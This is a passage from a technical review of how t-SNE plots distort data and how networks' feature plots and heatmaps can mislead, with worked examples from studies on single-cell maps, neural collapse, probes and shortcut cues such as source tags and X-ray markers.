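With high probability, every cluster is then visible on the map, meaning that any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the cluster. With 1,000 points and γ = 0.1, the factor in the second condition is 1.69, so points in different clusters need to be only 1.3 times as far apart as typical points in the same cluster. This example only illustrates the scale, because the proof assumes a large dataset. The first condition is harder to meet in practice, since a single pair of near-duplicate photographs can violate it.

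Both theorems assume that the data is clustered and conclude that the map is too. Someone looking at a plot has to infer from clusters in the map that the data is clustered. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this inference can be badly wrong. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves the map unchanged.

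Suppose a point has one neighbour in its own cluster at distance 1 and one in another cluster at distance 3. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to both gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.4. This addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of the neighbour probability formula by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same, although the second neighbour was three times as far away as the first and is now only 4% farther.

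The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. It is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is now the average distance to the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but an average silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original. They constructed such a dataset for gene data from 2,638 blood cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart.

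The clusters in the impostor are weak, but they are present in the data. Each point's neighbours are in the same order as in the original data, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would do equally well on both. The map cannot show how large the gap between clusters is compared with their spread. t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. This can help, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all the points are almost equally far apart. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances by no more than about 1% and obtained very different maps.

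t-SNE also tends to draw a gap where two groups overlap. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, mapped 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians, froze the map and added one more point. They moved this point in a straight line from one group's centre to the other's and recorded where its dot would go. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the dot jumped from one cluster to the other. A point halfway between two groups therefore looks like a clear member of one of them.

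Data can have clusters that a t-SNE plot doesn't show. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the two groups. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the plot, because in so many dimensions the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. PCA still showed both groups. In a test on 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points halved the plot's silhouette score. The researchers added these points deliberately, so the results don't show how often such points occur in ordinary data.

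### Whether one group is tighter than another

Wattenberg and his co-authors also mapped two Gaussian clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. The clusters looked about the same size on the t-SNE map because t-SNE searches for a separate width for each point. If a point's neighbours are at distances 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3, the search finds a width ten times as large and the probabilities stay the same.

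In another experiment, two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions shared the same centre, but one was 50 times as tightly packed. At perplexity 30, the map correctly showed the tight group inside the loose one but made the tight group far too large. At perplexity 50, the loose group became a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* proves that when two Gaussians share a centre and one is 1.5 to 10 times as spread out as the other, t-SNE makes at least the tighter one visible as a cluster. A t-SNE plot can therefore reveal that two groups differ in density, but not by how much.

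### Whether two groups are close

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* tested whether t-SNE preserves distances between clusters, using three Gaussians of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50, the map reproduced the spacing well. At lower perplexities, the three clusters looked equally far apart. At 100, the spacing was right but one cluster looked much too small. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities up to 100 gave a good result.

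The spacing between clusters returns if the perplexity increases with cluster size. With 200 points per cluster, a perplexity of 200 gives a good map. But this rule is of little use for real data, where clusters differ in size and nobody knows the sizes in advance.

Part of the distortion at high perplexity arises because t-SNE measures similarity in the data with a curve whose width varies from point to point, but uses the same curve for all the dots on the map. A variant of the older SNE that gives each dot its point's width reproduces the three clusters correctly at almost any perplexity. This works because these data lie in or near a plane. Widths from data with many dimensions do not carry over to a plane in this way.

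### Whether a point is an outlier

An outlier's distance from the other points hardly affects its neighbour probabilities. Suppose the squared distances from an ordinary point to its three neighbours are 1, 2 and 3, while those from an outlier are 10,001, 10,002 and 10,003. The differences between the squared distances are the same, so t-SNE gives both points the same probabilities. It therefore pulls the outlier towards its nearest neighbours as strongly as if they were close.

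Bergam and colleagues prove that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, the gap between one dot and all the others cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest of the plot (counting any diameter below 1 as 1), however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice, they seldom saw gaps of more than 0.2 times the diameter. In financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the others, whereas PCA kept most of them apart.

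This conflicts with Jeon and colleagues' view that t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers. They rely on a user study in which people found outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both results can be right, since an outlier may land visibly outside every cluster in one dataset and inside a cluster in another. The fraud example shows that a dot inside a cluster is weak evidence that the input is ordinary. A central position does not show that a group is typical either, because small and very distinct groups of cells can end up in the middle of a map. Measuring each point's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original vectors is a safer way to find outliers.

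### Whether the points form a path

A continuous path in the data can break or tangle in a t-SNE plot. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard t-SNE program with its default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start tangled the line, and the later updates could not untangle it. A much larger exaggeration factor and smaller steps recovered the line.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* gives the example of a trefoil knot, a single closed loop. At perplexity 2, two of five runs produced a circle, and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture. But high perplexity does not always prevent breaks. When Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE at perplexity 150 on 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it split the sheet into two pieces.

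Biologists read paths in t-SNE plots of cells as one type of cell developing into another. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested a common program that uses each cell's neighbours on the plot to draw arrows showing how the cell is likely to develop. Changing the perplexity from 17 to 50 could reverse the arrows, break a path or add a new one.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

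Chari and Pachter's paper started a wider dispute about whether such maps are useful at all. In their datasets, each cell is represented by a list of activity levels for many genes. Following standard practice, they reduced each list with PCA, usually to 50 numbers, and then to two with t-SNE or UMAP.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest on the map. They measured the difference with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the listed cells that are on both lists. If the lists share 14 cells, they contain 46 different cells in total, and the distance is 1 − 14/46, or 0.70. The average in their maps was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell lost more than half of its neighbours. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another on the maps, and these rankings had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in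 the gene data.

Some distortion is unavoidable. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, but Chari and Pachter found groups of up to eight nearly equidistant cells in the gene data. On the maps, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within such groups was 4 to 200 times as high as in the original data.

To show how arbitrary the maps are, they trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. They scored the picture for how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on the spread within types. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

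Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They added four measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, using the same three datasets:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types predicted correctly from ten nearest dots | over 90% | under 62% |
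| Ten nearest neighbours kept | 15–40% | under 5% |
| Silhouette score of cell types on the map | higher by over 0.3 | – |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and cell types (AMI) | higher by over 0.25 | – |

The two papers largely agree on how many neighbours t-SNE keeps. Keeping 40% of them corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.75, which is in line with Chari and Pachter's figure despite the different neighbourhood sizes. Lause and colleagues add that the neighbours t-SNE loses are usually replaced by other cells of the same type. A t-SNE map is therefore a good guide to a cell's type, even though it is a poor guide to which particular cells are most alike.

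The cell types in these datasets came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that produce clustered plots. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types. t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA and the elephant-shaped embedding did not.

Their silhouette result is harder to interpret, because a high score on a t-SNE map is not evidence of strong separation in the data. The cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene data, and Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide. But Bergam and colleagues later proved that t-SNE can draw equally clear clusters from strongly and weakly separated data.

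Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using them for further calculations. They disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data. The elephant does not refute this use, since it fails to separate cell types. Chari and Pachter's warning applies more to using the maps for confirmation. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* reports that researchers in several fields also use them this way. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph to cluster the data and to draw the map. A match between the clusters and the islands on the map is therefore not independent confirmation.

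### Better settings and repeated runs

Some distortions depend on the settings. Jeon and colleagues cite guidance that recommends initialising with PCA, using a high learning rate, and combining several neighbourhood sizes, for example perplexity 30 with a perplexity of 1% of the number of points.

One test used 15,500 synthetic points in fifteen clusters, which belonged to three larger classes. With default settings, t-SNE showed all fifteen clusters but scattered them regardless of class. It kept on average 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept almost none. PCA preserved distances better: distances in its plot had a correlation of 0.85 with those in the data, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE. Starting t-SNE from the PCA plot improved the arrangement of the clusters without losing neighbours. Raising the perplexity also improved the arrangement but lost some fine detail.

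The same settings also improved the map of 23,822 cells from the mouse brain. The default map mixed islands of excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and other cells together, and the new settings placed related types near each other.

Running t-SNE with several perplexities and random seeds shows which features depend on these choices. A break that moves from run to run, as in the trefoil knot, is probably an artefact. The starting positions have to be random for this test, not taken from PCA. *Machine-learning clustering of close-in exoplanet populations* (2026) compares maps at different perplexities with the Procrustes disparity, which is 0 if two maps match after shifting, rotating and rescaling. The paper reports values from 0.136 to 0.242 and interprets them as a sign that the arrangement is stable.

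Rerunning t-SNE cannot reveal every fault. Bergam and colleagues' impostor dataset produces the same maps as the original data at every perplexity, so a weak cluster can look strong in every run.

### Scoring the whole map

Several scores measure how well a map preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are points that are among the k nearest on the map but not in the data. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) gives the formula

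T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

where the second sum covers the false neighbours j of point i, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank among i's neighbours in the data. A related score, continuity, penalises neighbours that the map has lost.

A map can have high trustworthiness even when half the neighbours it shows are false. Suppose a map has 1,000 points, k is 10, and five of each point's 10 nearest neighbours on the map are false. If these false neighbours rank 20th in the data on average, each adds an average of 20 − 10 = 10 to the sum, which comes to 50 per point and 50,000 in total. The formula divides this total by 9,845,000 and subtracts the result from 1, giving a trustworthiness of 0.995. A random map would score about 0.5 rather than 0.

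The exoplanet paper similarly reports a map with a trustworthiness of 0.983 to 0.995 that kept only 64% to 78% of the original neighbours. Most of the false neighbours must therefore have been just outside the nearest neighbours in the original data. The map is good enough for identifying groups, but not for finding the planet most similar to a given one.

*AutoManifold* (2026) makes the share of neighbours kept easier to interpret by rescaling it so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The map in the example would score about 0.49.

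### Scoring single points

An average over the whole map can hide a small region that is badly wrong. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) therefore gives each point its own reliability score, which is the correlation between two lists of distances on the map. The first list contains the point's distances to the half of the dataset that is nearest to it in the original data, ordered from nearest to farthest in that data. The second contains its distances to the half that is nearest to it on the map, ordered from nearest to farthest on the map.

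For example, suppose each list has three entries and the three nearest dots on the map are at distances 1, 2 and 3. If these are also the three nearest points in the data, in the same order, the lists match and the score is 1. If the three nearest points in the data are instead at distances 9, 2 and 5 on the map, the score is −0.57.

To decide which scores are too low, scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells, makes a new map and computes the scores again. It labels a point dubious if the point's score is at or below the 5th percentile of these random scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th.

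Xia and colleagues applied scDEED to a published map of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the cells were dubious. One type of neuron appeared as two separate clusters, although their gene activity was hardly distinguishable. One of these clusters was made up of dubious cells. Another type appeared as a continuous band where gene activity indicated two groups. At a perplexity of 230, the share of dubious cells fell to 0.51% and the two neuron clusters merged. This perplexity was chosen because it gave the fewest dubious cells, so the fall in their number is weak evidence for the new map, and the comparison with gene activity is better evidence.

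Liu and colleagues propose two scores that measure how stable a dot's position is. The perturbation score measures how far the dot moves when its input changes moderately, and is high where t-SNE has torn a continuous structure apart. On the split Swiss roll, it marked the points at the tear, while scDEED and an older method, EMBEDR, labelled most of the map unreliable. In a test with image features, it also helped find unfamiliar pictures that t-SNE had placed inside ordinary clusters. When an unfamiliar picture was paired at random with an ordinary one, the unfamiliar one scored higher about 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose which points to inspect, but not to remove points automatically.

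Liu and colleagues' singularity score measures how strongly the map responds to tiny changes. When high scores appear at random places across the map, the perplexity is probably too low, and they recommend raising it until the highest scores stop falling quickly. On 421 mouse stem cells, this method gave a perplexity of 25, while one of scDEED's two selection rules gave 3. The map at 25 preserved neighbourhoods better, scoring 0.56 on that measure compared with 0.50 for the map at 3.

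Singularity scores are much faster to compute than perturbation scores. On a laptop, computing the singularity scores for all 5,000 images took 16 seconds, while an exact perturbation score took 35 seconds for a single point. Approximations and a preliminary screening reduced the time for perturbation scores to about half a second per point.

More recent work tries to show what the map has lost. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* introduces a software package that displays local distortion on the plot itself. *MEDAL* (2026) notes that point-by-point scores are not always comparable across datasets, methods or settings, and do not measure how much of the original data can be recovered from the map. It therefore trains one network to reproduce the finished map from the data and another to reconstruct the data from the map.

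## What t-SNE plots of a network's features show about the network

Researchers usually plot a network's features by taking the feature vectors of labelled images from the last layer before the class scores, applying t-SNE and colouring each image's dot by its label. If the colours form separate groups, they conclude that the network has learned to distinguish the classes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents the plot as a way to check this.

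*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes other uses of t-SNE plots. Researchers compare plots from different layers or stages of training, and look for networks that have learned too little or fitted the training data too closely. Some replace the dots with small copies of the images, which can reveal subgroups within a class, such as red and green peppers.

### Separation and accuracy

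In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) examined how t-SNE plots of a network's features relate to its training and accuracy. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one with four hidden layers on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10).

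Each plot shows 2,000 images as dots. To measure separation, the researchers calculated the share of each dot's six nearest neighbours that had the same label as the dot. They call the average of these shares the neighbourhood hit. With ten equally common classes, randomly placed dots would score about 10%.

| Images | Features | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test | Raw pixels | 89.1% | – |
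| MNIST, test | Fully connected, untrained | 83.8% | – |
| MNIST, test | Fully connected, trained | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, test | Fully connected, untrained | 20.9% | – |
| SVHN, test | Fully connected, trained | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| SVHN, training | Fully connected, trained | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| SVHN, test | Convolutional, trained | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| SVHN, training | Convolutional, trained | 93.8% | 99.9% |
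| CIFAR-10, test | Convolutional, trained | 53.4% | 78.7% |

(The network features come from the last hidden layer. The SVHN test accuracies are for the whole test set, the others for the plotted images.)

On MNIST, the untrained network scored 83.8%, slightly less than the raw pixels did, so most of the separation in the trained network's plot did not require training. On the house numbers, training raised the score from 20.9% to 67.0%, so it produced most of the separation there.

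The more accurate of the two SVHN networks also had the better-separated plot, but this relationship did not hold across datasets. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the fully connected SVHN network, despite a much lower neighbourhood hit. According to Rauber and colleagues, clear separation implies that the classes are easy to tell apart, but poor separation does not imply that they are hard to tell apart.

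In the plots, each digit in the SVHN data also formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. Converting the photographs to images of edges, which removes this difference, raised accuracy by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one. The plots also revealed a wrong label on one of the only two plotted training images that the convolutional network misclassified, though a list of misclassified images would have revealed it just as well.

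### Why training points separate

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so the network can classify an image correctly only if the image's vector lies on the right side of certain flat boundaries. Training adjusts the earlier layers so that this holds for as many training images as possible. A network that fits all its training labels has therefore separated its training vectors by label, even if the labels are wrong.

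Further training usually makes the separation more extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept training them long after they had fitted nearly all the training labels. The vectors of each class converged towards their average, a tendency called neural collapse. The class averages also became equally far from one another. In a fully collapsed layer, the arrangement of the clusters therefore contains no information about which classes are similar.

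Neural collapse does not require meaningful labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that it persisted in large networks trained on random labels. A plot of such a network's training features could show perfectly separated colours even though the network had learned nothing about the classes that would help with new images.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for neural collapse. It uses "noise-free" to mean that identical or very similar vectors should have the same label, so this condition doesn't necessarily conflict with the random-label result. A large enough network can meet the condition by giving every randomly labelled image a distinct vector, and can then move each vector according to its label.

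### Held-out images, layers and baselines

Images the network did not train on provide a better test. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class averages. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero for training images but not for test images.

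Hui and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With fewer images, the training clusters were tighter, but the test clusters were looser and the network generalised worse, so tighter training clusters were a sign of a worse network in this experiment. The networks trained for a limited time, however, and they expect that the training ratio would eventually reach zero for every dataset size.

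Collapsed features can also be less useful for other tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to distinguish animals from objects, then trained it further to recognise eight classes, such as cats and trucks. The more the features had collapsed in the first stage, the lower the accuracy in the second. A t-SNE plot of the first-stage features would therefore have looked best, with two compact clusters, when the features were least useful for the new task.

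*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) studied label noise by taking two classes from each of four image datasets and replacing between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones. It measured memorisation as the distance from the vectors of these relabelled images to the average test vector of their true class. The more a network had memorised, the more the test vectors of each class spread out relative to the distance between the classes.

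Label noise can thus leave the clusters clean in the training plot but spread them out in the held-out one. The spread has other possible causes, such as too few training images. Because t-SNE often hides differences in spread, it is better to compute the variance ratio than to judge the plot by eye. Held-out images also don't reveal a misleading cue that they share with the training data. If the wolves in the test photographs stand in snow too, a network that detects only snow will still separate them from the huskies.

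A t-SNE plot also depends on which layer it shows. In the fully connected SVHN network, the neighbourhood hit was 52.8% in the first hidden layer and 67.0% in the last. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) follows pictures of clothing through many layers of a network. Bags formed two clusters up to layer 49, and these had merged by around layer 163 or 173. Sneakers and ankle boots were connected at first but had separated by layer 101. An early layer may therefore be better for finding hidden subgroups in the data, because later layers can remove differences that the labels do not require. But overlap between classes in an early layer does not mean that the network ultimately confuses them.

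Two other networks can serve as baselines. An untrained network shows how much of the separation comes from the images themselves, as some of it does on MNIST. A network trained on shuffled labels shows how well training can separate the network's own training images when the labels are meaningless.

### The missing decision boundary

Readers often take the gap between two clusters for the network's decision boundary. In a network with a linear last layer, the boundary between classes a and b consists of vectors h that give both classes the same score:

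(w_a − w_b) · h + (c_a − c_b) = 0

Here w_a and w_b are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and c_a and c_b are its constant terms. For vectors of 512 numbers, this is a flat surface with 511 dimensions. t-SNE uses only the vectors, not the weights, so the plot doesn't show this surface. Swapping the weights and constants for "cat" and "dog" would swap the network's answers but leave the plot unchanged.

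A dot's distance from the gap between clusters does not measure the network's confidence. In one of Rauber and colleagues' plots, two training images of the digit 7 lie beside the cluster of 1s, yet the network classified both correctly. The researchers suggest this could be a sign of overfitting but warn against drawing conclusions from a few dots.

Classes can even overlap completely in a plot when a straight boundary separates them perfectly in the original space. Suppose six feature vectors have two numbers each:

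- Class A: (0, 1), (10, 1), (20, 1)
- Class B: (0, −1), (10, −1), (20, −1)

The second number is positive for A and negative for B, so a horizontal line separates the classes. But each point's nearest neighbour is 2 away and belongs to the other class, while the nearest point of its own class is 10 away. A t-SNE plot that preserved the nearest neighbours would show three pairs of dots, with both colours in every pair.

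*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) reports similar cases in sentence vectors from BERT. Small classifiers sometimes sorted the vectors accurately into two classes even though the t-SNE plot showed no clusters.

They also produced the opposite effect by selecting points from vectors of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences that showed no clusters. They took the two most distant vectors of opposite classes as seeds, then kept the half of the data that was closest to its own class's seed or farthest from the other one. In a t-SNE plot, this half formed two clear clusters. A random half would not have formed them, so readers of a plot that shows only some of the data need to know how the researchers chose the points.

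### Measuring separation in the original space

Three common measures use the feature vectors directly instead of the plot. All three need held-out images, because training images can score well even when their labels are meaningless.

Nearest-neighbour label agreement is the average share of each vector's k nearest vectors that have the same label. It is calculated like the neighbourhood hit, but with distances between vectors instead of between dots. In the six-point example it is 0% for k = 1, so a low value does not rule out a perfect linear boundary. Class imbalance can produce a high value. If 95% of the images belong to one class, the agreement is about 90% even for randomly placed vectors.

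A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the recorded vectors while the network stays unchanged. In the example it can reach 100%. Its accuracy on its own training vectors means little when the vectors have many dimensions, since a linear classifier can fit almost any two-class labelling of 500 vectors with 512 numbers each. At the last layer, a probe for the original classes largely repeats what the network's accuracy shows. A probe is more informative in earlier layers, or for a property the network was not trained to predict, such as which hospital a scan came from. Even then, an accurate probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, not that the network uses it.

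Probes also need a baseline. Bhattacharya and colleagues used probes with one hidden layer, which can find curved boundaries too. Their probe for ambiguous sentences did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts did about as well, and in one comparison it reached 66% while the probe reached 58%. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT represents ambiguity. The probe for complex sentences did beat the word counts, but this result may partly reflect length, because the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones 14.

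The silhouette score approaches 1 when classes are tight and far apart, and is negative when vectors are closer on average to another class than to their own. In the example, the mean score is −0.27 even though a boundary separates the classes perfectly. A class made up of several distant groups, such as light and dark versions of a digit, can also score low even if a classifier can identify it easily.

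### Two published plots

In *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?* (2024), Cheng, Yan and colleagues tested t-SNE on features whose arrangement they could see directly. They trained detectors on real faces, two kinds of manually blended face, and deepfakes. They designed their training method to arrange the features in that order, with gradual transitions from real to fake. In two toy models, one trained with this method and one without, they reduced the feature vectors from 512 numbers to two so they could plot them without t-SNE.

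When Cheng and colleagues applied t-SNE to the same features, the clusters looked much the same, but the gradual transitions were no longer accurate. The features already had only two dimensions, so t-SNE lost the transitions even without reducing the number of dimensions. Cheng and colleagues compared the plots by eye, and a detector limited to two features may arrange its features differently from the full detector. The stronger evidence for their method is its performance on three other datasets, where its average AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.781 for ordinary training on the same kinds of image. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face.

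Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordering of Channel and Spatial Attention*, use t-SNE plots to support an improvement in accuracy. They tested 18 combinations of attention modules, which reweight feature maps, in a VGG16 network on 11 datasets. For two of the datasets, they plotted the features of the plain network beside those of the network with the best combination. Accuracy rose from 92.25% to 93.47% on abdominal CT images and from 99.01% to 99.30% on blood cells. They describe the clusters from the network with attention as more compact, with clearer boundaries, and consistent with the better scores.

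The second improvement amounts to about three images in a thousand, which would be hard to see in a plot even if t-SNE showed compactness reliably. Because Liu and Jiang plotted only the best-performing combinations, the plots could not show whether clusters look looser when accuracy falls. The combination that did best on the CT images lowered accuracy on the blood cells to 98.66%, so plotting its blood-cell features could have tested this.

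## Finding misleading cues in training data with heatmaps

Researchers usually look for misleading cues with heatmaps, because a t-SNE plot does not show which part of an image separates the classes. They have found several cues this way, including some in widely used datasets. Researchers have to add known cues to the data themselves to measure how often heatmaps fail to highlight a cue, or highlight one that the network does not use.

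### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% on a separate test set. Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%.

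The heatmaps showed where the cue was but did not identify it, since a bright patch on a face could also mean that the network used age, expression or a surgical mask. The errors suggested that it used gender, and the improvement after retraining supported that reading. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the imbalance without a heatmap, but someone would have had to think of counting them.

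The network can't have relied on gender alone. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of the search results, the average of 78% for doctors and 93% for nurses. According to a later version of the paper, the genders were balanced across the two classes in the test set, so the rule would be right only half the time there, while the network was right 82% of the time.

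### The source tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network classifier with one that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image statistically. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC photographs and recognised horses with excellent accuracy.

The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through a model, layer by layer. Each unit's share of the score goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the class score.

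The heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small line of text naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text. Nobody had noticed it in the collection of 9,963 photographs, and test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the text too.

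Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show directly that the tag changes the answer. The researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

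### Sorting heatmaps automatically

Nobody can carefully inspect thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This method links each heatmap to similar ones and looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
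4. Use the eigenvalues of the grid of links to judge how many distinct groups there are. In the usual form of the method, groups with no links between them produce one eigenvalue of zero each, so a run of tiny eigenvalues followed by a jump reveals the number. For example, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.41 would suggest four groups.
5. If desired, display the heatmaps with t-SNE, one dot per heatmap.

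A person then looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common. The groups come from step 3, and the t-SNE plot only displays them. The plot can make them look more distinct than they are, because t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on the source tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing pictures of different shapes to a common size puts it in different places. If so, a cue that appears in a different place in every photograph would be hard to find with SpRAy.

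SpRAy also found a cue that the neural network used and the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded the photographs at the borders. In the aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected cue, at least when the cue stays in one place and someone compares the maps of a whole class.

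### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a kind of network that many groups built early in the pandemic. The training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, with X-rays without COVID-19 drawn from 112,120 images taken at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

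The saliency maps often highlighted the image edges, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. The maps also sometimes highlighted the lungs, and a paper that printed only those examples would have made the networks look sound.

To test this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. A marker in the style more common among COVID-19 patients raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds. This suggests that the networks used the patient's position, which differed between the sources.

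Patient position differed in a similar way in the Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained there may also have come from misleading cues. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at a new hospital isn't enough to rule such cues out.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

These cases show that heatmaps can find misleading cues, but they give little indication of how many cues go unnoticed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted cues themselves. They placed every bird in a dataset on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

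They tested 15 heatmap methods, though not Grad-CAM. First they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Most methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. They then weighted the ideal map by the method's own heatmap of the background without an animal, and all the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. The second comparison is lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, had the highest score on the second comparison, 0.98, but scored only 0.075 on the first.

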